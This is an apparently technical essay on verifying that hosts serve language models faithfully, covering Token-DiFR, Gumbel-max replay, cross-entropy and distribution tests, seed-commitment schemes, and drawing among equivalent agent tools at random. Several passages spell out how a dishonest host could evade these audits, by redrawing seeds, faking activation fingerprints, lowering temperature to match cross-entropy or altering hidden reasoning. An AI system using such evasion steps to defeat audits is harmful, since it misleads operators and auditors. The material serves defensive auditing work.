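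Much of the trouble with Kimi K2 came from how the serving software handled prompts and tool calls, not from random sampling. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's test of the model on vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. On about 4,000 test requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls and the vLLM version produced 218. The software had left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. It also garbled empty messages in the history and rejected calls whose identifiers had a slightly unusual format. Fixing these problems raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000. Some of the remaining failures were calls to tools that the request hadn't offered, which Moonshot's service prevents with constrained decoding.

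According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported for a later version, K2 Thinking, came from misused decoding parameters. Moonshot's interface now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode.

The company's current test would miss a skew among equivalent tools. It checks whether a host calls a tool on the same requests as the official service and whether the inputs have the right format, but not which of five weather services it calls. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version of the test with 2,000 requests, uses an F1 score to measure how well the two services agree on when to call a tool. The score is twice the number of requests on which both called a tool, divided by their total number of calls. Even an honest host would score below 100% at a temperature of 1. Suppose that out of 1,000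 requests, 250 always lead to a call, 150 do so half the time and the rest never do. Two runs of the same model would then make about 325 calls each and agree on about 288, for a score of 88%.

The other case did involve sampling. In late August 2025, Anthropic changed the code that picks each token of Claude's replies. As Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains, the change exposed a fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut could drop the most probable token altogether. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault came and went depending on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. Anthropic's evaluations missed the drop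 in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. (Karvonen and colleagues also blame this bug for Thai and Chinese characters in replies to English prompts, but Anthropic traces those to a separate misconfiguration.)

A fault like this can considerably change which tool an agent chooses. If an agent picks service A 99% of the time and the software drops the top token in 5% of choices, the other services' combined share rises from 1% to about 6%. An auditor might then look for the cause in the tool descriptions and find nothing.

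### Gumbel-max sampling

To check a random choice, an auditor has to know exactly how the software made it. Many serving programs, including vLLM, use *Gumbel-max sampling*, which adds random noise to each token's logit and picks the highest total:

1. The software removes the tokens that top-k and top-p exclude.
2. It uses the seed to generate a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for each token and converts it into noise with the formula $g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$.
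3. It multiplies the noise by the temperature $T$, adds it to the logit $z_i$ and picks the token with the highest total, $z_i + T g_i$.

For example, the earlier pair of tools has logits of 2.0 and 1.0, and the temperature is 1. If the seed produces the random numbers 0.48 and 0.86, these become noise of about 0.3 and 1.9. Adding the noise to the logits gives totals of 2.3 and 2.9, so the agent picks the second tool even though its logit is lower.

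Over many seeds, this procedure gives the same probabilities as the softmax formula. With two tokens, the chance that the first has the higher total is

$$P(z_1 + Tg_1 > z_2 + Tg_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\frac{z_1-z_2}{T}\right)}$$

which is 73% here, as before. The advantage for an auditor is that all the randomness is in the noise, and anyone with the seed can recreate the noise.

### Token-DiFR

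Karvonen and colleagues use this in a method called *Token-DiFR*, short for token divergence from reference. The auditor needs a trusted copy of the model and checks a reply as follows:

1. The host and the auditor agree on the model, its numerical precision, the decoding settings and the seed.
2. The host generates the reply in the usual way, with no extra work.
3. The auditor runs the prompt and the finished reply through the trusted copy together. This gives the logits at every position in one pass and handles tokens three to five times as fast as writing them did.
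4. At each position, the auditor recreates the noise, adds it to the logits and finds the token that should have won.
5. The score is the winning token's total minus the total of the token that the host reported.

If $\hat t$ is the token that should have won and $t^*$ is the reported one, the score is

$$\delta = (z_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (z_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

The gap is 0 when the two tokens match. In the example, if the host claims the agent picked the first tool, the gap is 2.9 − 2.3 = 0.6. Different rounding in the host's calculations could explain this only if it widened the difference between the two logits from 1.0 to at least 1.6, which would raise the first tool's probability from 73% to at least 83%.

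Whether rounding can plausibly explain a gap depends on the model and the hardware. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B honestly on the same type of processor as the auditor's copy, only about one token in 1,000 had a gap above 0.12. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on a different type of processor, about one in 100 had a gap above 0.6. These rates cover all tokens, most of which are easy to predict. The first token of a tool's name is often harder to predict, so large gaps may be more common there even when the provider is honest. A single gap of 0.6 therefore doesn't prove tampering, but it is a reason to check more calls.

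The score can also jump when a token lies near the top-p cut-off. If the host's rounding puts the token just inside the cut-off and the auditor's puts it just outside, the gap is infinite. The method caps such scores at a fixed maximum, but an honest host can still produce a few scores at that maximum.

Passing the test means that the host drew the tool from the model's own distribution. The test doesn't detect bias in that distribution, so a model that is strongly biased toward service B passes as easily as an unbiased one.

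### How much text the test needs

In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between host and auditor, and with a minor misconfiguration often more than 95% still did. A faulty host therefore usually gives the right token, so the auditor has to combine evidence from many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues averaged the scores over batches of different sizes and compared honest batches with faulty ones. The table gives their results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models to check. Each number is the chance that a faulty batch scores higher than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

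| Tokens per batch | Wrong seed | Model stored at 4-bit precision | Working memory stored at 8-bit precision | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

A host saves memory and money by storing a model at lower precision, known as *quantization*. The test detects a 4-bit version within 300 tokens, which is ten or fifteen short tool calls. The temperature error is much harder to detect. With matching hardware, a few thousand tokens were enough for all three models. But when the honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B came from a mix of A100 and H200 processors, their scores varied so much that the test, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, missed the error even with 10,000 tokens.

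That miss matters little for tool selection, because raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 lowers the first tool's share in the example only from 73% to about 71%. An auditor who only counted choices would need about 4,700 independent runs to detect the difference. Karvonen and colleagues didn't measure how much quantization changes tool choices, so an auditor who detects quantization should still compare selection shares with the full model's.

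The researchers recommend checking a random sample of traffic, because a systematic fault shows up everywhere. Intermittent faults are harder to detect. One of Anthropic's other bugs at first sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong kind of server. An auditor would need 373 independent requests for a 95% chance of reaching such a server even once. Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", so a user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to return there, while an auditor using a single account might never encounter the fault. An auditor does better to spread test requests over several accounts and times of day.

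### Scoring the tool's name separately

The average over a whole reply can hide a change to the one token that determines which tool is called. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 replies of 500 tokens each, and in 50 of them the host has replaced the model's choice with its own weather service, leaving an average gap of 3 at the replaced token. This raises the average score over all 500,000 tokens by 0.0003, which nobody would notice because the averages for honest setups of Qwen3-30B-A3B differed by about 0.02 between processor types. If the auditor scores only the first token at which the offered tools' names differ, the same 50 changes raise the average by 0.15.

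A simulated bug provides some evidence for this. Karvonen and colleagues made the software ignore the model's probabilities for 1% of tokens and pick one of the top two at random. For Qwen3-30B-A3B with mixed hardware, averaging the scores as usual didn't reveal the bug. When they set all but the largest 0.01% of scores to zero before averaging, the test separated faulty from honest batches perfectly with 10,000 tokens. They didn't test tool names, but a replaced tool is the same kind of rare, large deviation, and the auditor also knows where to look for it.

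The direction of the mismatches also helps show whether rounding caused them. Over many different requests, rounding is unlikely to favour one company's service. If the host's tool name differs from the one the auditor's copy produces in 60 cases, and the host reported service B in 55 of them, rounding is a poor explanation.

The auditor still has to score the rest of the reply. If the agent reasons before choosing a tool, a host could alter a phrase in the reasoning so that the model chooses service B. The tool's name would then exactly match what the model would choose given the altered reasoning.

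Constrained decoding can make an honest host look dishonest when the model names a tool. If the host's software blocks the names of tools that the request didn't offer and the auditor's doesn't, the auditor may find that the model should have chosen one of those names. The auditor has to apply the same restrictions before scoring. Karvonen and colleagues didn't evaluate constrained decoding or *speculative decoding*, in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. For speculative decoding, they suggest that the host record how it arrived at each token.

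### Keeping the random numbers in step

A shared seed is useful only if the host and the auditor use the same random number for the same token. If the software draws numbers from one long sequence and the host's server uses an extra one at the tenth token, every later token gets the wrong random number, and the host looks as if it had used a different seed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes samplers that avoid this by deriving each token's randomness from a hash of the seed and the token's position. The auditor can then check any token without reproducing the earlier draws.

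Both sides also need to use the same sampling method. Hugging Face's software and Ollama, another program for running models, use the *inverse probability transform*. This method places the tokens' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws one random number, and picks the token whose interval contains it. With probabilities of 73% and 27%, a random number of 0.48 selects the first tool, whereas Gumbel-max sampling with the noise above selected the second. Both methods select tokens with the correct probabilities, but a replay with the wrong one will produce mismatches throughout. A very high mismatch rate from the first token is therefore more likely to mean that the generators are out of sync than that the host is cheating.

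### Tests without a shared seed

Many hosts don't accept a seed or don't publish their sampling code. The easiest alternative is to send requests at temperature 0, where there is no sampling noise, and check that the host always chose the token with the highest logit. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's scores were close to those of the full-precision model, and Silicon Flow's matched its advertised 8-bit version. The other three diverged more, but two of them used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. An older template could also change which tool an agent picks, so the auditor should compare templates before suspecting that the weights differ.

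A host could cheat this test by serving the full model at temperature 0 and a cheaper one otherwise. To check production traffic at higher temperatures, the auditor has to compare distributions instead.

**Cross-entropy**, the logarithm of perplexity, measures how unlikely the host's tokens are under the trusted copy of the model. To detect quantization, it needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR, but it detected the temperature error that Token-DiFR missed on mixed hardware. Both measures come from the same logits, so there is little reason not to calculate both.

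A dishonest host can still pass a test of average cross-entropy. Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B to 0.89 so that its average cross-entropy matched the full model's, and the test then did little better than chance. The test has a simpler weakness when applied to tool selection. If two services each have a probability of 50%, picking either one adds $-\ln 0.5$, or about 0.69, to the total, so a host that owns one of them could send it every call without changing the average.

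**Model Equality Testing**, by Gao and colleagues, needs only text. It compares a set of the host's replies with a set from a trusted source and asks whether both could come from the same distribution. Its statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, uses a function $k$ that measures how similar two replies are:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are replies from the trusted source, and $y$ and $y'$ are replies from the host. Gao and colleagues compare replies character by character or token by token. An auditor of tool selection could instead set $k$ to 1 if two replies call the same tool and 0 if they don't. The formula then reduces to the sum of the squared differences between each tool's share of the trusted source's calls and its share of the host's, so it would detect a host that moved calls between two equally probable services.

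According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models produced output that didn't match the reference weights. A mismatch doesn't show whether the host quantized the model, changed the prompt or made an error in sampling.

**The rank-based uniformity test**, by Zhu and colleagues, takes one reply per prompt from the host and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model. It uses the copy's probabilities to rank the host's reply among the copy's. If the host is honest, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. The test couldn't reliably distinguish 8-bit models from unquantized ones.

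| Test | What the auditor needs | What the host must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Weights and the host's sampling method | Text and a shared seed |
| Token-DiFR at temperature 0 | Weights | Text |
| Cross-entropy | Log probabilities from a trusted copy | Text |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Log probabilities and about 100 replies per prompt from a trusted copy | One reply per prompt |
| Model Equality Testing | Many replies from a trusted source | Many replies |

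Karvonen and colleagues argue that any test of distributions can be manipulated because many different replies are consistent with the same distribution, but they demonstrate an attack only on cross-entropy. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the rank-based test as robust to hosts that try to evade it. The paper also cites earlier work that found software-only tests unreliable against subtle substitutions.

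A test can also work on one model and fail on another. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tried a simple text classifier on replies that Gao and colleagues had released. The classifier identified quantized versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on the 8-billion-parameter one.

### Why activation fingerprints don't verify sampling

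Another method, *Activation-DiFR*, has the host compress the model's internal activations at each token into a few numbers, called a *fingerprint*, and send them with the reply. The auditor runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model and compares the fingerprints. The host doesn't have to share a seed. Karvonen and colleagues detected 4-bit quantization this way with only two tokens.

The fingerprints show that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. Suppose the model picks service A and the host replaces the call with one to service B. The host can run the altered text through the correct model and send those fingerprints, which will match perfectly. Consistent with this, Activation-DiFR scored about 0.51, close to guessing, for both a wrong seed and a wrong temperature with 16 tokens and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

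One defence of fingerprints is that faking them requires running the full model, so a host that wants to cut costs saves nothing by cheating. But a host that earns money from each call to service B will be willing to pay for an extra pass.

### Are zero-knowledge proofs fast enough?

A *zero-knowledge proof* would let a host prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the model's weights. In principle, the calculation could include the random draw, but producing the proof is slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, so proving a 25-token tool call would take about 18 hours. Another takes 803 seconds to prove one token from a 13-billion-parameter model, after 986 seconds of preparation. Those models are several years old and much smaller than today's leading ones. In 2026, Alves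 and colleagues still put the time to prove one full pass through a language model at minutes to hours, even with specialised hardware.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes a looser guarantee for models in ordinary use. The host would show that the reply came from the agreed weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule, and that the fraction of tokens breaking the rule is below a public threshold. Such a threshold suits someone worried about quantization, but it may be too loose for tool selection. If it were 1%, a host could change up to four tokens in a 500-token reply, and changing one is enough to redirect the call. Tool-name tokens would need a separate, much stricter threshold.

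### Who chooses the seed

Token-DiFR checks that the reply follows from the seed. If the host picks the seed, that is not enough, because it can keep drawing until it likes the result. Suppose the host owns a weather service that the agent picks 20% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten draws picks it is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

The host then reports the seed that worked, and the auditor finds no gap at any token. If the agent doesn't reason before the call, the redraws take almost no extra compute, because the logits at the tool's name are the same for every seed and the host only has to generate new noise.

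Alves and colleagues have the client sign each request, including its seed and decoding settings, before the host runs it. This stops the host from redrawing, but it leaves the choice of seed to the operator. An operator who wants to favour its own service could try seeds until one selects that service, then log only that one. With an open model, it could do this on its own computers without the host knowing.

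The seed should therefore depend on a value that neither side controls, and they should fix the rule for producing it before the request. One way is for each side to contribute a number:

1. The host chooses a long random number for the next request and gives the operator its hash.
2. The operator sends the full request, including the tool list, together with a random number of its own.
3. The host combines the two numbers with the request's place in the sequence, and the hash of the result becomes the seed.
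4. After the reply, the host reveals its number. The auditor checks it against the earlier hash and recalculates the seed.

The host can't change its number after seeing the operator's, and the operator can't predict the seed while writing the request. An operator who knew the seed could keep changing a harmless phrase in the prompt until the model chose the tool the operator wanted.

The host can still calculate the result and falsely report a server error if it dislikes the outcome. A retry must therefore reuse the same seed, and the log must include failed requests. The scheme also fails if the operator and the host work together or are the same company. In that case, a third party has to supply one of the numbers.

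### Closed models and hidden reasoning

Token-DiFR and Activation-DiFR both require the model's weights. For a closed model such as Claude, only the developer and anyone it gives access to the weights can run either method, and other auditors have to rely on the model's text. Developers have reason to run such checks themselves, since comparing against a reference copy might have caught Anthropic's dropped tokens sooner than its evaluations did.

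The auditor can compare the same model on different platforms. Anthropic sells Claude through its own interface, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, and the token-dropping bug affected Anthropic's interface but not the other two. Suppose the bug had affected 5% of the choices of an agent that normally picks service A 73% of the time. A's share would have been 69% on Anthropic's interface and 73% elsewhere. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 2,400 independent runs per platform. The comparison wouldn't show which platform was at fault.

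Hidden reasoning is a further obstacle, even for an auditor who has the weights. The logits at the tool's name depend on every token before it, so the auditor can't recalculate them from a summary of the reasoning. The hidden reasoning may also contain nearly all the randomness, as in the earlier example of an agent that almost always follows its own recommendation.

A host could send a hash of the complete reply, including the hidden tokens, each time it answers. In a dispute, the host would show the tokens to an inspector with access to the weights, and the hash would prove that they hadn't been changed since. The inspector could then run Token-DiFR on the whole reply, if the seed had also been fixed in advance. Without this, an outsider can detect that a closed model's choices have changed or differ between platforms, but not that the host has steered them the same way everywhere from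 the first day, because there would be no unsteered choices to compare them with.

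## Choosing among equivalent tools by an outside random draw

Telling an agent to "pick one at random" from five equivalent weather services usually doesn't work, because language models are bad at choosing randomly on request. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for 200 random picks in each of several formats. It chose 42 in 78% of draws from 1 to 100, 7 in 97% of draws from 1 to 10, and heads in 85% of coin flips. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of draws, and when they told it not to pick 7, it picked 3 in 71%. An agent told to stop favouring one service may likewise switch to another favourite.

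Models newer than GPT-4o vary widely. In 200 draws from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked 47 every time. GPT-5.4 picked its most common number in only 11% of draws, but it used just 59 of the 100 numbers, while 200 fair draws would use about 87. When told to choose evenly among the numbers 1 to 5, which is much like choosing among five services, GPT-5.4 picked one of them 46% of the time.

### Why the instruction fails

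The sampling software makes the random draw, so an instruction to choose evenly works only if it makes the tokens' scores (logits) nearly equal. Instructions about probabilities can instead widen the gap between them. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. The gap between the two logits grew from 6.5 without the instruction to 14.75 with it, and the model answered A all 200 times. Turning that gap into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and the interface allows at most 2.

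Training a model to follow instructions seems to make it worse at sampling from a requested distribution. In three model families, the total variation distance from the requested distribution averaged 0.19 to 0.20 before this training and 0.34 to 0.54 after it. Jang and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for single answers teaches it to repeat the best one.

Better prompts didn't help much. Across eight instructions tried on GPT-4o, the average distance stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. One instruction told the model to make up a number between 0 and 1 and choose A if it was below 0.7. All of its numbers fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always chose A.

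Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) found similar failures in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*. They asked 11 models for numbers from 15 probability distributions, with 1,000 separate requests for each. Ten of the models failed the statistical test on every distribution. A test with 1,000 draws can fail a model for fairly small deviations, but many of these were large. On a 70/30 choice, seven models were off by about 30 percentage points, as they would be if they always gave the more likely answer. The researchers also told six models to spread the correct answers to quiz questions evenly over positions A to D. GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of them in position C and 4.5% in position A.

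The language of the prompt can change the result too. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, had seven models flip a coin 50 times in each of several languages. GPT 5.1 answered heads 84% of the time in English and 54% in Chinese, while Qwen 3.6 Plus answered heads 32% of the time in English and 74% in Chinese. An operator who tests a prompt only in English can't assume it works in other languages. Replacing the option labels with Greek letters, shapes or random codes didn't even out the models' choices, so renaming the tools is unlikely to work either.

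Models are much better at stating probabilities than at following them. When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o write out the requested distribution and used ordinary code to draw from it, the distance between the draws and the requested distribution fell to between 0.01 and 0.045, about what chance alone would produce in 200 draws. Asking the model for a list of 20 picks also gave nearly the right proportions, but it wrote the list in almost the same order every time, so an application that used only the first item would keep calling the same tool.

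### Verbalized rejection sampling

Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, tested a method that leaves part of the random choice to the model. Ordinary code proposes an outcome at random, and the model decides whether to accept it. If the model rejects the outcome, the code proposes another. If $P(x)$ is the desired probability of outcome $x$ and $Q(x)$ is the probability that the code proposes it, the model should accept it with probability

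$$A(x) = \frac{P(x)}{M\,Q(x)}$$

where $M$ is the largest value of $P(x)/Q(x)$. For a 70/30 split between services A and B, the code can flip a fair coin. The model should then accept A every time and B about 43% of the time. If it wrongly accepts B 60% of the time, A still gets 62.5% of the calls, so an error of 17 points in the acceptance rate moves the final split by only 7.5.

The researchers tested 101 target probabilities between 0 and 1 and added up the errors. For Llama-3.1 70B, the total fell from 19.81 with direct requests to 6.08 with the method. The average error per target fell from about 20 percentage points to 6. A perfect sampler would have had a total of about 3, because chance alone produces some error with only 100 samples per target. Across four models, the method cut the error by more than half in most cases.

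Part of the improvement came from the new prompt. When the code always proposed the same outcome, leaving the model to supply all the randomness, Llama's error was 11.86. But the models often left out $M$ when calculating the acceptance probability. With an instruction to include it, the error was 18.45 with a fixed proposal and 7.36 with a random one, so in that version nearly all of the improvement came from the code's random proposal.

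For an even split between equivalent tools, the method has no advantage over a plain random draw. In that case $M$ is 1 and the model should accept every proposal, so the code makes the whole choice and the model can only introduce errors. For uneven splits, each rejected proposal requires another model call. The experiments mainly covered choices between two outcomes, so it is unclear how well the method would work with five tools.

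### Filtering first, then drawing

Blankenstein and colleagues use a model only to decide which tools can do the job, and leave the choice among them to code:

1. The search component returns a list of candidate tools.
2. A small model reads the request and the list, and returns only the tools that can handle the request.
3. Ordinary code draws one of these tools at random.
4. The drawn tool replaces the original list, so the agent sees only that tool and writes a call to it.

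They tested the second step with Qwen3-14B on 1,000 requests, each with eight candidate tools, of which two to five were suitable. The filter's precision, the fraction of returned tools that were suitable, was 0.996. Its recall, the fraction of suitable tools returned, was 0.886. It returned exactly the right set for 69% of requests. A uniform draw from the returned tools would pick an unsuitable one for only two or three of the 1,000 requests.

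In a separate test on the five-tool groups, filtering and drawing lowered GPT-4.1 mini's combined bias score from 0.380 to 0.094. The tool score fell from 0.338 to 0.108 and the position score from 0.422 to 0.079. Both are still well above the noise floor of about 0.036 for 500 independent runs, so some bias probably remains. The researchers tested the full method on only one agent model.

### How bias survives the draw

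The draw is fair only among the tools that reach it. If two services can do the job and the filter drops one, the code "draws" from a list of one. This happened often in the filter test:

| Suitable tools | Requests | Recall | Exactly the right set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 0.772 | 54.3% |
| 3 | 200 | 0.885 | 73.5% |
| 4 | 300 | 0.963 | 91.0% |
| 5 | 200 | 0.861 | 53.5% |

For the pairs, the filter never returned an unsuitable tool. It returned both suitable tools for 163 of the 300 requests, and the recall figure implies that it returned exactly one for the other 137 (46%), leaving no real choice. The overall split would still be even if the filter dropped each service of a pair equally often, but if it always dropped the same one, the other would get about 73% of the calls.

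Blankenstein and colleagues take the average recall of 0.89 as a sign that the filter is not biased. But recall measures how many suitable tools the filter drops, not whether it keeps dropping the same ones. An auditor can check this from a log of the filtered lists. If $S_q$ is the filtered list for request $q$, a uniform draw gives tool $i$ an expected share of

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q:\, i\in S_q}\frac{1}{|S_q|}$$

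over $n$ requests. This calculation needs no random draws, so a skew in the result comes from the filter or the search rather than from bad luck in the draw.

The agent can also fail to call the tool that the code drew. One weather service still got too few calls when a random draw chose the tool, and Blankenstein and colleagues suggest that the model may struggle to use it even when it is the only tool available. The log should record both the tool the code drew and the tool the agent called. If the code drew that service as often as the others, it got too few calls because the agent failed to call it when it was drawn.

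Because the filter almost never added an unsuitable tool, an operator could run it twice with the list in different orders and keep every tool that either run returned. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it wouldn't recover a tool that both runs dropped. For a small catalogue, it is safer to test in advance which tools are equivalent and store them as a group. The model then only has to identify a weather request, for example, and the code draws at random from all the weather services.

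Another way to build the list is to compare what each tool needs and does. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) proposes filtering tools by their preconditions and effects, given the task's current state and goal. In principle, the filter would treat two weather services with the same inputs and outputs the same way, regardless of how their providers described them. But the method aims to show the agent as few tools as possible, so an operator would have to make sure it keeps all the equivalent ones.

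The search can remove tools before the filter runs. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) reports a test with 3,251 tools in which a fixed shortlist of five never included the correct tool on the hard requests, where that tool ranked between 6th and 20th. With such a shortlist, a weather service that always ranks sixth would never enter the draw. An operator can use a longer shortlist here because the agent sees only the tool that the code draws.

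Drawing at random makes persuasive wording less useful to providers, since praise can't raise a tool's chance of being chosen once the tool has passed the filter. But it gives providers a reason to list the same service several times. If one of five weather services is listed under three names and the others under one each, it has three of the seven listings and gets 43% of the draws. To prevent this, the code can draw a provider first and then one of that provider's listings.

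### Uniform or weighted draws

A uniform draw suits tools that are equally good. If they differ in price or quality, the operator can give each tool $i$ a weight $w_i$ and draw from the suitable tools $S$ with probabilities

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j\in S} w_j}$$

For example, the weights for services A to E might be 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10. If A doesn't cover the place a user asks about, B and C each have a one-third chance of being drawn for that request, and D and E each have a one-sixth chance.

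The weights should come from measured results and actual prices, because a provider could influence weights based on its own description. If service A fails on 1% of requests and each of the other four fails on 5%, a uniform draw results in a 4.2% failure rate. Giving A 80% of the draws and the others 5% each lowers the rate to 1.8%, compared with 1% if every request goes to A.

By accepting the extra 0.8 points, the operator keeps getting evidence about the other services. At 10,000 requests a month, each would get about 500 calls, enough to estimate a 5% failure rate to within about two points. Random assignment also makes the comparison fair, because no service gets only the easy requests. If the weights change or some services are sometimes unsuitable, the log has to include the probability of each draw so that an analyst can adjust for it. Blankenstein and colleagues tested only uniform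 draws.

### Drawing per request or per user

A fresh draw for each request spreads the calls evenly, but the same user may get slightly different forecasts from one question to the next. The operator can instead assign each user to one service by hashing the user's ID with a fixed secret, converting the result to a number between 0 and 1, and using that number for the draw. The user then keeps the same service as long as the secret, the weights and the list of services stay the same.

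A fixed assignment spreads calls less evenly when there are few users or when some are much more active than others. With 40 equally active users and five services, the average distance from an equal split would be about 0.13 even if the assignment were fair. If one user makes half of all requests, a single service would get at least half of the calls. A user may also be stuck with a service that works badly in their area.

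With either method, the operator should fix the random number in advance and log it with the list of suitable tools and their weights, so that an auditor can repeat the draw exactly.

### Shuffling the list only

The simplest remedy is to shuffle the tool list before each request and let the agent choose as usual, but this corrects only position bias. Qwen3 235B still had a tool score of 0.330 with the list rotated.

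Shuffling had a modest effect in a related test. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer survey questions in the role of many different people and compared its answers with those of real respondents. On 13 questions, changing the order of the answer options between calls reduced the total variation distance between the model's answers and the real ones from 0.481 to 0.416.

Shuffling can also raise costs, because an application can reuse a stored copy of the prompt only up to the point where the text changes. An operator can limit the increase by putting the equivalent tools at the end of the list and shuffling only those.

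### When a draw is the wrong choice

Tools that differ in safety shouldn't be in the same draw. If one weather service sells users' locations and the others don't, giving it a weight of 10% exposes about one request in ten to that risk. The operator should remove such a service before the draw.

Some tasks need the same tool throughout. An agent that books a hotel through one service usually has to cancel through the same one. A comparison of this week's temperatures with last week's could be misleading if the figures come from different services. In these cases, the code should draw once at the start of the task and keep the result until the task is finished, even if that takes several conversations.

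A user's preference should override the draw. Someone who asks for a particular service, or already pays for an account with one, has given the agent a reason to choose it. These requests should be marked in the log so that an auditor can leave them out when comparing each tool's share of calls with its intended weight.

Drawing again after a failure is safe for a weather lookup but not for every action. If a payment service takes the money and then times out before confirming, a second draw could send the same payment through another service. The code should check whether the original payment went through before drawing again.
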